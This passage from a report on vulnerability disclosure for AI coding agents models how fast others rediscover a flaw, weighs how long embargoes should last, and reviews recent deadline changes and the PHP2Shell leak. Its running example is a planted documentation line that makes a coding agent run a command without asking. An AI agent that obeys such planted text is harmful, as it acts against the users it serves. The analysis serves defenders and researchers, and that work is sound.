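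Different tools came much closer to independence. Wu and colleagues compared four tools on 64 flaws in the encryption library wolfSSL that people disclosed later. The tools found 35, 22, 15 and 3 of the flaws. Together they found 43, compared with the roughly 50 expected if they were independent. So ten people running one popular scanner with its default settings may find little more than two or three of them would, but if the ten use different methods, each may add nearly as much as the simple formula predicts.

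Searchers differ even more in ability than in method. Kim and colleagues tested models on the same targets with the same token budget, and the number of flaws each model found ranged from 4 to 116. GPT-6 Sol found 116, including 43 in the last third of its budget, so one well-funded searcher can matter more than dozens of casual ones.

A reviewer can also read faulty code without finding the flaw. For 77 of the 110 findings that still worked nine months later, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw there. The number of people who have looked at an agent's source code is therefore a poor guide to how many know about its flaws.

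Counts of researchers can mislead for a similar reason. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, 1,297 outside people reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases and only 198 in its development releases. People rediscovered 8.63% of the stable flaws, which took 81 days to fix on average, and 4.26% of the development flaws, which took 12 days. Per day before the fix, the development rate was about three times as high, despite the smaller number of outside reporters. Google's own searching probably accounts for part of this. The rest is consistent with new code containing flaws that are easier to find, and most AI agents consist of new code.

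Someone about to start testing an agent also adds more to the estimate than someone who has tested it for a year without reporting the flaw. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 bounty programmes, models each researcher's chance of finding another bug as a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the previous one.

The researcher who found a flaw can produce the most useful evidence about it by starting a fresh session with an ordinary prompt, letting the model search the product again, and repeating this perhaps nine times. If every run finds the flaw, the results from Paina and colleagues suggest that other people's models will usually find it too. If no run does, the flaw is probably hard to find. The test requires prompts without hints from the original discovery, such as the name of the right file.

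The estimate also depends on how the researcher found the flaw. Paina and colleagues compared bugs of the same type and found that, for the median type, Luna's runs overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other AI searches are therefore more likely to find a flaw that came from an AI search than one that somebody noticed while using the product.

### Giving easy and hard flaws different rates

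We can let the hazard λ vary smoothly from flaw to flaw instead of sorting flaws into two groups. The researcher doesn't know λ for this flaw, so we treat it as a random draw from a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The curve has a mean m, the average hazard per day, and a shape k, which sets how unequal the hazards are. If k is large, nearly all flaws have a hazard close to m. If k is 1, half have a hazard below 0.69m and a tenth have a hazard above 2.3m. Lower values of k make the hazards even more unequal.

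Averaging the constant-hazard chance of no rediscovery, exp(−λT), over the gamma distribution gives (1 + mT/k)^(−k), so the chance of rediscovery is

P(T) = 1 − (1 + mT/k)^(−k)

As k grows, this turns into the constant-hazard formula. To get m from a measured share p over t days, rearrange it:

m = (k/t) × [(1 − p)^(−1/k) − 1]

The table starts from one third of flaws rediscovered within 90 days and shows what each value of k implies for other periods.

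| Shape | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1% | 13% | 33% | 81% |
| k = 1 | 7.2% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| k = 0.5 | 8.5% | 16% | 33% | 59% |

Allowing for some flaws being easier to find than others raises the estimate for periods shorter than the measured one and lowers it for longer periods. The effect is modest between 30 and 90 days but large over a year, so k matters much more for keeping a flaw secret for years than for planning an embargo.

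With the gamma curve, the average hazard falls to m/(1 + mT/k) after T days in which the flaw stays secret, because a flaw that has stayed secret longer is more likely to be one that is hard to find. If the hazard were constant, a flaw that had stayed secret for 90 days would be as likely to come out the next day as it was on the first day.

### Checking the curve against published results

We can test the shape of the curve with repeated AI runs, using the number of runs in place of time. Paina and colleagues ran Luna ten times on the same projects, and 43% of the findings in one run were missing from another. In the Pillow test by Wu and colleagues, 24% of the second run's findings were new. For each study, we can set m from that percentage, then predict what share of the findings in runs six to ten would be new.

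| New findings in runs six to ten | Paina and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Predicted, same chance for every flaw | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Predicted, gamma with k = 1 | 10% | 4.4% |
| Predicted, gamma with k = 0.7 | 14% | 6.8% |

The equal-chance model fails badly, and a k between 0.7 and 1 does well in both studies. The test uses reported findings, some of which are not real flaws. False findings probably recur less reliably than real ones, which would lead to an underestimate of k.

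Paina and colleagues also fitted formal models to their runs. The data clearly ruled out a model in which every finding is equally likely, and another in which the chances vary but the number of possible findings is finite. The remaining model, a stable-beta process, has a core of findings that recur in most runs and an unlimited number of rare ones. The gamma curve is a simplification of this model. When the number of runs is large, their fit declines at the same rate as a gamma curve with k of about 0.7.

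Simecek and colleagues used a different model, in which the odds that a scanner finds a flaw depend on the scanner's strength minus the flaw's difficulty. Even after accounting for both, repeated scans gave more similar results than independent scans would. Repeating a scan is therefore less informative than adding an unrelated one.

The older records suggest more inequality between flaws. RAND's data imply that 21% of flaws became public in the first year and that about 51% were still secret after five. Starting from the same 21%, a constant hazard predicts that 31% would still be secret after five years, k = 1 predicts 43%, and k = 0.5 predicts 50%. In the Chrome records, about 20% of flaws with one duplicate got another. Equal hazards predict about 6%, and k = 1 predicts 11%. A k of about 0.3 would match the 20%, though some of the extra duplicates probably come from flaws that stayed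 open longer.

k = 1 is convenient but probably a little high, so a calculation that uses it is worth repeating with k = 0.5 to see whether the answer changes.

The gamma curve fits worst in the first few days. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* estimated the daily chance of rediscovery for unpatched flaws, which dropped quickly in the first few days and then levelled off into a long tail. This is good evidence that the hazard falls over time, since patches can't explain a decline among unpatched flaws. But the drop is much sharper than the gamma curve allows. With k = 1 and one third of flaws found in 90 days, the average hazard takes about 180 days to halve. The formula may therefore underestimate the risk in the first week, particularly for a flaw in newly released code.

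The curve also leaves out changes in how much attention a product gets. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, compared several models of the total number of flaws found in an operating system over time. In their own model, discovery speeds up as a product gains users and slows down as people move on and fewer flaws remain. It fitted the history of Windows 95 well, while simpler models missed the slowdown at the end. A new agent that is gaining users is in the early phase of their model, where the hazard for a given flaw may rise from month to month.

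### Estimating the hostile share

If every searcher finds flaws at a constant rate, the chance that the next finder is hostile equals the attackers' share of the total rate. If 10 of 50 equally effective searchers are attackers, that chance is 20%. If each attacker is twice as effective as each honest researcher, it rises to 33%. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) also models discovery as a race in which a searcher's chance of being first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's.

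Nobody can count all the attackers who find flaws, so known exploitation gives only a minimum. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* identified 37 exploited flaws among 25,358 valid reports for Chromium (0.15%) and 18 among 6,066 for Firefox (0.3%). Those shares leave out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers found but didn't use. The report totals also include many flaws that no attacker would want. High-severity flaws made up 71% of the exploited Chromium flaws, compared with 45% of those that outsiders reported. An estimate should therefore assume that attackers make up a larger share of the finders when a flaw lets them run commands on a developer's computer than they do for the average bug.

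A vendor's reporting rules can also change the share of searchers who are attackers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) examines the hurdles that bounty platforms have added to keep out low-quality AI-written reports, such as deposits and compulsory proofs of concept. These deter honest researchers but not attackers, who never file a report. In the paper's main example, a higher hurdle reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If attackers made up 20% of equally effective searchers before the change, they would make up 42% afterwards, although in the model the remaining researchers search harder, which offsets some of this increase. Duplicate reports would also fall, so the vendor could easily conclude that the flaw had become harder to find.

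The examples below assume a hostile share of 20%. No study has measured this share for agents, and any value from 5% to 50% would be defensible.

### One flaw under three assumptions

Suppose the researcher wants to know how likely a hostile finder is to discover the documentation flaw within 30 or 90 days. If h is the hostile share of the overall hazard λ, the hostile hazard is hλ, and the chance of hostile rediscovery within T days is 1 − exp(−hλT). For simplicity, this assumes a constant hazard.

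| Assumed rate, all finders | λ per day | Hostile, 30 days | Hostile, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's yearly rate, 5.76% in a year | 0.00016 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One third in 90 days | 0.0045 | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| One third in 14 days | 0.029 | 16% | 41% |

RAND measured the 5.76% figure, but using it here assumes that an agent flaw would behave like the flaws in the stockpile RAND studied. The "one third" is also an assumption, echoing Bagnall's guess about Samba, as are the 90-day and 14-day windows.

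The low case suits a flaw that took unusual skill to find. For a newly discovered flaw, RAND's first-year rate of 21% fits better and raises the 90-day risk to 1.2%. The middle case seems reasonable for a flaw that a current model finds in only some runs. The high case fits a flaw in a popular product that turns up in nearly every run.

The choice of case affects the 90-day risk far more than the other inputs do, moving it from 0.3% to 41%. Changing the hostile share from 5% to 50% also has a large effect, raising the middle case from 2% to 18%. Replacing the constant hazard with a gamma curve at k = 1 only moves the middle case from 7.8% to 9.1% and the high case from 41% to 39%. Rerunning the search is therefore a better use of a researcher's limited time than refining the formula.

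These figures assume that the flaw stays open for the whole period even if honest people find it too. If the vendor instead fixes the flaw as soon as a duplicate report arrives, the risk is the chance that a hostile finder discovers it before then, which is h × [1 − exp(−λT)]. Over 90 days, that chance is 6.7% in the middle case and 19% in the high case. Acting immediately on the first duplicate could therefore lower the risk in the high case by at most 22 percentage points, from 41% to 19%.

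### Revising the estimate

The gamma distribution makes updating simple. If n independent duplicates arrive within T days, the new average hazard is

(k + n) / (k/m + T)

With k = 1 and m = 0.0045 a day, k/m is 222 days. This m is the constant hazard from the middle case, but with k = 1 it implies 29% rediscovery in 90 days, slightly below one third. If one duplicate arrives within ten days, the estimate rises to 2/232, or 0.0086 a day, nearly double m. If 90 days pass with no duplicates, the estimate is instead 1/312, or 0.0032 a day, about 30% below m.

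| What happens | New hazard, k = 1 | New hazard, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One duplicate in 10 days | 0.0086 (1.9 times) | 0.0124 (2.8 times) |
| Three duplicates in 10 days | 0.0172 (3.8 times) | 0.0289 (6.4 times) |
| No duplicates in 90 days | 0.0032 (down 29%) | 0.0025 (down 45%) |

One early duplicate therefore changes the estimate much more than three quiet months do. With k = 1, the estimated hazard would halve after 222 quiet days. If the researcher believes more strongly that some flaws are easier to find than others and uses k = 0.5, both kinds of evidence change the estimate more.

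The risk of hostile rediscovery rises and falls with the overall hazard as long as the hostile share stays the same. With k = 1, the chance of hostile rediscovery in the next 30 days is 2.6% before any new evidence. After one duplicate within ten days, the chance for the following 30 days is 5.0%. The gamma formula still applies after an update, with k + n in place of k and the new average hazard in place of m.

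### How the estimate goes wrong

| Problem | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Several duplicates come from one talk, leak or set of shared notes | The estimate of independent discovery is too high | Reports arrive together after an event and share wording or test files |
| Hostile finders never report | The hostile share is too low | Attacks appear, or an exploit goes on sale, with no earlier duplicate |
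| A new model makes the flaw easier to find | The hazard is too low from the release date onward | Reports about the product jump, or a rerun with the new model finds the flaw |
| Duplicates exist but the researcher never hears of them | Silence lowers the estimate too far | The vendor stops answering, or rejects similar reports as out of scope |

If three duplicates trace back to the same conference talk, the researcher should count them as one event at most. The embargo may still fail early, because other people heard the talk too, but that risk comes from a leak, so the estimate of independent searching should not rise fourfold. Reports from strangers who happened to use the same AI model still count separately.

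The formula does not account for the release of a new model. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) represents AI progress by multiplying a baseline discovery rate by an acceleration factor, and the same approach works here. Suppose the middle case applies for 30 days, and then a release makes everyone four times as likely to find the flaw on any given day. The chance of hostile rediscovery over the full 90 days rises from 7.8% to 22%. The factor of four is invented, but a jump of that size is plausible, since Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol discovered 4.6 times as many flaws as Grok 4.7 for about the same cost. A lack of rediscoveries before the release is little evidence about the hazard after it, so the researcher should rerun the search with the new model on the day it comes out.

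Silence is evidence of a lower hazard only to the extent that the researcher would have heard about a duplicate. If v is the chance of hearing about one, vT replaces T in the updating formula. With k = 1 and m = 0.0045, 90 days without hearing of a duplicate cut the estimated hazard by 29% if the vendor always tells the researcher about duplicates, by 17% if it does so half the time, and by 4% if it does so one time in ten. v may be close to zero for a vendor as unresponsive as Cursor was to Mindgard.

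Even a complete record of duplicate reports would cover only honest finders. A lack of duplicates suggests that the flaw is hard to find, which lowers the estimated rate at which attackers will find it. That inference fails if attackers are searching where honest researchers aren't. Prompt injection may be such a case when a vendor refuses to accept reports about it, because the refusal leaves honest researchers little reason to search without reducing attackers' incentive.

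## Setting the length of the embargo

An estimate of how soon an attacker will find a flaw is only half of what the embargo decision needs. The other half is how soon the vendor will fix it. It is easiest to compare the two one day at a time. A researcher should keep the embargo for another day if

f × B > g × W

Here f is the chance that the fix arrives that day, and B is the harm avoided by publishing after the fix instead of before it. The term g is the chance that a hostile finder discovers the flaw that day (the hostile share times the overall hazard), and W is the harm that a public warning would then have prevented.

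### A responsive vendor and a silent one

Suppose that publishing before the fix would lead to 100 more break-ins than publishing after it, and that a hostile finder working in secret would break into 50 machines whose owners would have protected them after a warning. Both numbers are invented. In the middle case of the earlier estimates, where people find a third of such flaws within 90 days and a fifth of the finders are hostile, g is about 0.0009.

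A vendor who takes 30 days on average to ship a fix has an f of about 3.3%. Waiting another day avoids 3.3 break-ins on average and causes 0.045, so the researcher should wait. A vendor who ignores the report might have an f of 0.1%, which means a 9% chance of a fix within 90 days. Waiting another day then avoids only 0.1 break-ins and still causes 0.045, so the researcher should still wait. But in the high case, where g is 0.0058, waiting causes 0.29 break-ins a day, which is more than it avoids, so the researcher should publish.

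The decision depends only on the ratio of the harm W to B. Early publication makes sense only once that ratio reaches f/g, which the table lists.

| Vendor | f per day | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes flaws in 30 days on average | 3.3% | 1,000 | 37 | 5.8 |
| Fixes flaws in 90 days on average | 1.1% | 340 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Silent | 0.1% | 31 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

The threshold is 33 times lower for the silent vendor than for the 30-day vendor, but only about six times lower in the high case than in the middle case. For flaws that AI models can find, the vendor's responsiveness therefore often matters more than the exact rediscovery rate. It is also easier to observe, since the researcher can ask for a release date. Uncertainty about rediscovery matters about as much only if the flaw might be as obscure as those in RAND's stockpile, where g is 28 times lower than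 in the middle case.

A vendor's chance of shipping a fix is rarely the same every day. If a release is due in D days and will contain the fix with probability F, the researcher should compare the whole wait:

F × B > [1 − exp(−gD)] × W

If a release is due in ten days, F = 90% and the hazard is at its high-case value, the chance of hostile rediscovery during the wait is 5.6%. Waiting is better unless W is more than 16 times B. Someone who applied the daily rule on the first day would wrongly publish, because f is close to zero then.

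The daily rule also undercounts attackers who already have the flaw. It assigns the harm from secret attacks to the day of discovery, but a warning on day 200 would still hinder an attacker who found the flaw on day 20. For a long embargo, it is better to replace g × W with q × w, where q is the chance that a hostile finder already has the flaw and w is the harm per day that a warning would prevent.

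Suppose a researcher expected a fix in 30 days and has now waited 211, as Mindgard did with Cursor. If the researcher lowers f as the silence continues, using the earlier updating formula with k = 1, f is now 1/(30 + 211), or 0.4%. In the middle case q is 17%, or somewhat less if the vendor would have noticed attacks. Waiting is then worthwhile only if early publication would do at least as much extra harm as 42 days of secret attacks. On day 30, with a vendor still on schedule, that threshold is less than one day.

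Following this rule openly would give vendors a reason to delay, because they could prolong the embargo indefinitely by always being a few days from a fix. A deadline announced in advance removes that option and may raise f. The rule is then most useful for choosing the deadline and judging requests to extend it.

### The deadlines that Google and Anthropic announced

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a stricter disclosure deadline at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Since November 13, 2026, the team's policy has been to publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Previously, vendors had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and users had another 30 days to install the patch.

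The fixed date also reduces negotiation with vendors. Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a single bug counted as fixed, and it now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the date.

Three days later Anthropic announced a faster change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The new deadlines apply to reports Anthropic sends on or after January 1, 2027.

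| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days, plus 30 for installing the patch | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 30 or 45 days from January 2027, depending on severity |
| Flaw under active attack | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days, unchanged |
| Vendor does not reply | Same publication date | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days |
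| Fix is unusually difficult | Rare exceptions, as for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws | Timeline agreed with the vendor, for example for critical infrastructure or changes to a technical standard |

Project Zero may also publish early if others have made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks. Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

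Both organisations cite rediscovery as a reason for the change. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and Silvanovich writes that language models have raised the risk of several parties finding the same bug. Neither announcement gives a rate, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is the right response.

A tripling of the rediscovery hazard would justify cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30, because the risk over the embargo would stay the same, assuming the hazard is constant within each period. Chrome's older rate was 9.5% in three months, and tripling that hazard gives 26% over the same period. This is below the one third assumed in the middle case, so a tripling is plausible, but the announcements don't establish it.

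### Whether serious flaws need shorter deadlines

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure date. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, gives serious flaws less time. The daily rule partly supports Project Zero's approach, because if one flaw is twice as damaging as another in every respect, B and W both double and the decision stays the same.

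But attackers choose what to look for, and the exploited Chromium flaws described earlier were disproportionately severe, so severity probably raises the hostile share. Vendors who fix serious flaws first will also find it easier to meet a short deadline for those flaws. Both points favour Anthropic's split, at least for an organisation that reports minor flaws as well as serious ones. The split is less useful to Project Zero, which reports only flaws of substantial severity.

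Extending the embargo from 30 to 45 days modestly raises the chance of hostile rediscovery, from 2.7% to 4.0% in the middle case and from 16% to 23% in the high case.

### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports the most flaws. They worried mainly that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that delaying disclosure still has some short-term benefit, so the deadline shrinks in stages.

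The strength of this objection depends on how often vendors would miss the new deadline. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors would fix some flaws just before day 90. The chance that a hostile finder first discovers such a flaw between days 30 and 90 is about 5% in the middle case and 25% in the high case. Moving the deadline to day 30 prevents the resulting harm, through either an earlier fix or a warning, but incurs B whenever the vendor misses the deadline. If B and W are equal, the change helps only if vendors miss the new deadline for fewer than 5% of these flaws in the middle case, or 25% in the high case.

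So the case for 30 days depends mainly on vendors patching faster. AI can help write patches, as Anthropic says, but Anthropic is still holding unpublished high- and critical-severity reports that have passed its 90-day deadline. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz points out that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

Vendors also told Project Zero that an aggressive deadline could make them fix its reports before more severe ones from other people. A vendor that can't meet the deadline might also stop trying. The gradual schedule addresses the second worry better than the first, since any enforced deadline gives some priority to the reports it covers.

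Volunteer maintainers have less capacity to speed up. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time for security reports (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the team published 15 CVEs between July 1 and October 21 and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Anthropic offers to supply a patch or mitigation where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings, but this helps only with Anthropic's own reports.

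Another objection concerns what happens after the fix. Bagnall argues for simultaneous patching because models quickly turn patches into exploits, which is also why Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days. The two positions are compatible, because if a patch reveals the flaw, secrecy after the patch has little value, but getting the patch to every distributor at the same time has more. Bagnall also noted that some engineers spend their whole careers planning upgrades of the cloud software OpenStack, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically, so one process may not suit every project.

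### The proposal to give up embargoes

In April 2026, Stanley made a more radical suggestion on the oss-security mailing list, to stop embargoing flaws found with a language model and assume that others could trivially find them too. Stanley's projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days. In a follow-up, Stanley explained that the flood of private reports was causing accidental leaks, and that working in public would let many more people help.

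Jacob Bachmeyer supported the idea, arguing that maintainers never know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the results. Bachmeyer also pointed out that working in private can delay the patch. In the same thread, Alan Coopersmith listed the Linux kernel and the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS as projects that seemed to agree.

Greg Dahlman objected that it matters how someone found the flaw, because almost anybody can run a small model on a desktop computer, whereas some searches cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also doubted that dropping an embargo would produce fixes sooner, because treating a flaw as an emergency interrupts maintainers' other work and should be reserved for serious problems. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends the traditional practice of keeping details private until a fixed version exists.

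To compare these positions roughly, suppose a project needs 30 days to fix a flaw in private but five in public. Publication would let every interested attacker know about the flaw for five days before the fix, while under the embargo a hostile finder would know about it for an average of 0.4 days in the middle case and 2.5 days in the high case. The embargo is better in both cases, even though the fix takes longer, and counting the additional attackers that publication attracts would increase its advantage.

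Bachmeyer's position is stronger the more likely it is that an attacker already knew of the flaw when the report arrived. In the middle case, if all the attackers together do no more damage per day than one would in secret, the two approaches break even when that chance is about one in six. If they do three times as much, the break-even chance is about one in two. The proposal therefore suits easy flaws in projects that can merge a fix within a day or two, which may be why it appeals to kernel developers. It is a poor general rule for everything that involved an AI model.

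Bachmeyer also suggested that a duplicate report could be a signal to drop the embargo. Under the earlier updating formula with k = 1, one duplicate within ten days nearly doubles g in the middle case. The break-even ratio then falls from 37 to 19 for a vendor who fixes flaws in 30 days, and from 1.1 to 0.6 for a silent vendor. A duplicate is therefore a good reason to press a responsive vendor to hurry, but it justifies early publication mainly when the vendor is silent.

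Stanley ended up making a smaller change, reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services on embargoed reports.

### The PHP embargo of October 2026

Two critical PHP flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, illustrate these arguments. Under the right conditions, they let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. A PHP developer had found the first signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. The two finders were connected, because Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme. Wiz reported a further line of attack on August 24.

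PHP released the fixes on October 21, 71 days after the first report. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 10 and a 60-day deadline on October 10, before the fixes were ready. A stricter deadline might not have produced a faster fix, because the PHP Foundation says the problem was already its security staff's top priority and that they worked through weekends. The affected code handles memory and errors for nearly every request, and changing it risked breaking many third-party extensions.

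The embargo held until two days before the planned release. On October 20, a forum user posted the two CVE numbers and claimed that the flaws let attackers take over servers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user did not know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP brought the release forward by a day.

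Chainguard, which distributes ready-made builds of open-source software, released fixed versions of PHP more than six hours before everyone else. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that they had seen only people probing and trying.

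Lorenc also described how easily Chainguard had found the flaw. On October 16, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue with its own tools, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. Because of the hint, this wasn't independent rediscovery. But if naming the product is enough of a hint, an embargo loses much of its value once people know that the product has a serious flaw.

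It is unclear whether attackers did the same. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That would have been about three days before the forum post. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts before the release. Attempts can fail, though, and the PHP security team had identified no working exploit by then. Attackers succeeded soon afterwards, compromising 24 firewalls by October 28, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, nevertheless judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

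Chainguard's decision looks hard to justify under the day-by-day rule. The full release was hours away and almost certain, so waiting would have added little risk even at a high hazard. Releasing early protected people who used Chainguard's builds but let attackers study the fix while most PHP users did not yet have it. If Lorenc was right about active attacks, asking PHP to release early for everyone would have been easier to justify. PHP had publicly reserved the right to do that, although distributors were still packaging the fix.

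The leak did lead authorities in several countries to tell operators to prepare, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig. A warning without technical details can evidently prevent some harm, so W was well above zero.

Close to 100 vendors were taking part in the embargo, according to Adermann. If each has a 0.1% chance per day of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is about 10% a day and 50% over a week. The 0.1% is invented, but the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. A long embargo is safest if only the people writing the fix know about the flaw until the last few days, when the distributors are told.

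More time did not guarantee a complete fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to issue another patch on November 19 because an October fix was incomplete. A different PHP flaw had become public two days after the October release, and its fix was also not due until November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Users were therefore exposed for nearly four weeks to a flaw that attackers could read about, which is the outcome vendors fear from short deadlines.

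### How fast agent vendors produce fixes

The Project Zero and Anthropic deadlines cover flaws that those organisations report to others. They don't bind an outsider who reports a flaw in Claude Code or Gemini CLI. That person chooses the deadline, subject to any conditions the vendor attaches to a reward. Those conditions are worth reading before submitting a report.

Wiz's reports about symbolic links give a rough value of f for agents. Google took 85 days to fix its product and AWS took 83. Cursor took 34 or 98 days, depending on whose dates are right. Augment and Windsurf had announced no fix after 146 and 128 days. Using the longer figure for Cursor, that makes three fixes in 540 product-days, or an f of about 0.6% a day. (This leaves out Claude Code, because Anthropic rejected the report.)

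An f of 0.6% gives a break-even ratio of about six in the middle case and about one in the high case. Waiting and publishing may therefore be about equally harmful for an agent flaw that nearly every search finds. The sample is very small. Some vendors also disputed that the behaviour was a flaw, so f is probably higher for an undisputed bug. Still, no vendor released a fix within 30 days of Wiz's report, and at most one did within 60.

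### Hosted agents, installed agents and shared flaws

A hosted agent runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can protect every user at once by changing the service or temporarily turning off the tool that an attacker would misuse. Users don't have to install anything, and attackers get no patch to study. A short embargo is therefore reasonable, and there is little reason to continue it after the vendor has closed the hole. Confirming the fix is difficult because outsiders can't inspect the code. Silvanovich describes the same problem with software that vendors don't ship. For prompt injection, the researcher also needs to repeat the attack enough times to distinguish a real fix from an attack that failed by chance.

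Fixing an installed agent requires a new release, and users remain exposed until they update. If the agent is open source, the fix may reveal the flaw before the release is ready. A vendor that also runs the underlying model may be able to block known attack text on its servers in the meantime. If that works reliably, the researcher can treat it as an early partial fix, and B falls.

A flaw shared by several agents takes longer to resolve because every vendor has to fix it. Suppose six vendors work independently and each takes 30 days on average. The chance that all six have finished is only 6% on day 30 but 74% on day 90. At the slower rate estimated from Wiz's cases, it is less than 1% even on day 90, so waiting for every vendor could delay disclosure almost indefinitely.

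The researcher should notify all the affected vendors on the same day and give them the same deadline. If one vendor publishes its fix early, or another researcher publishes the idea, as Adversa AI did during Wiz's embargo, continued secrecy protects users much less, and warning users of the other products becomes more urgent.

Some vendors reply that the behaviour is intended. Dahlman quoted Cursor's reply that its agent's ability to read files without confirmation was "the current behavior by design". If that answer is final, f is zero, and the rule favours publication as soon as a warning would prevent any harm. But Cursor reopened the reports from Ravia's team after an appeal, so a researcher should allow a few days for one.

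Attackers may also already be using a flaw that the vendor dismisses. webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in the web-hosting software cPanel that attackers had reportedly used since February 23, 2026. According to an industry source, someone reported the flaw about two weeks before the public advisory of April 28, and cPanel first replied that nothing was wrong. Accounts of the timing conflict, but if these dates are right, attackers had been using the flaw for about seven weeks before the report. A shorter embargo could have removed at most the two weeks between the report and the advisory. Vendors should therefore check for past attacks when a report arrives.

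### Defensible embargo lengths for agent flaws

The lengths below are inferences from the day-by-day rule, the hazard estimates and the few fix times available for agents, not measured results or an industry standard. They assume that a fifth of finders are hostile and that B and W are similar in size. Each embargo starts when the researcher reports the flaw and ends with at least a public warning. The working attack can stay private for longer.

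| Kind of flaw or situation | Inferred embargo | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness bug in a hosted agent | 14 days | End it when the vendor has fixed the service |
| Harness bug in one installed agent, found by most repeated model runs | 30 days | Extend by up to two weeks for a release with a firm date |
| Harness bug in one installed agent, missed by repeated model runs | 60 to 90 days | Reconsider after an independent duplicate or a stronger model's release |
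| Design flaw shared by several agents | 60 to 90 days, with one date for all vendors | Warn users sooner if somebody publishes the same idea |
| Model weakness that a harness change can limit | 30 days | End it when the change reaches users |
| Model weakness with no protection in prospect | 14 to 30 days | Warn sooner if users can avoid the risky feature |
| Vendor does not reply | 30 days, with a coordinator involved after 15 | Extend if the coordinator obtains a firm date |
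| Vendor says it will not fix the flaw | About 7 days, to allow an appeal | Return to the row for that kind of flaw if the vendor changes its mind |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 0 to 7 days | Warn immediately if users can protect themselves |

If a flaw fits several rows, active attacks take priority, followed by the vendor's behaviour. Suppose the documentation flaw affects one installed coding agent and most model runs find it. The initial embargo is 30 days. If the vendor replies on day 5 that the agent is working as intended, the researcher should appeal and, if the answer stays the same, warn users around day 12. If the vendor instead schedules a fix for day 38, waiting the extra eight days is better than publishing on day 30, because the added chance of hostile rediscovery is under 5% even in the high case.

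## Deciding how much of an exploit to publish

When an embargo ends, the researcher still has to decide how much to reveal. There are five levels of disclosure, and each helps defenders and attackers to a different degree. The table applies these levels to the documentation flaw, in which a planted line makes a coding agent run a command without asking.

| What becomes public | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
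|---|---|---|
| Some coding agent has a serious flaw | A reason to watch for updates | A reason to search coding agents |
| Which agent and versions it affects | Users can check whether they have it | One product to search instead of dozens |
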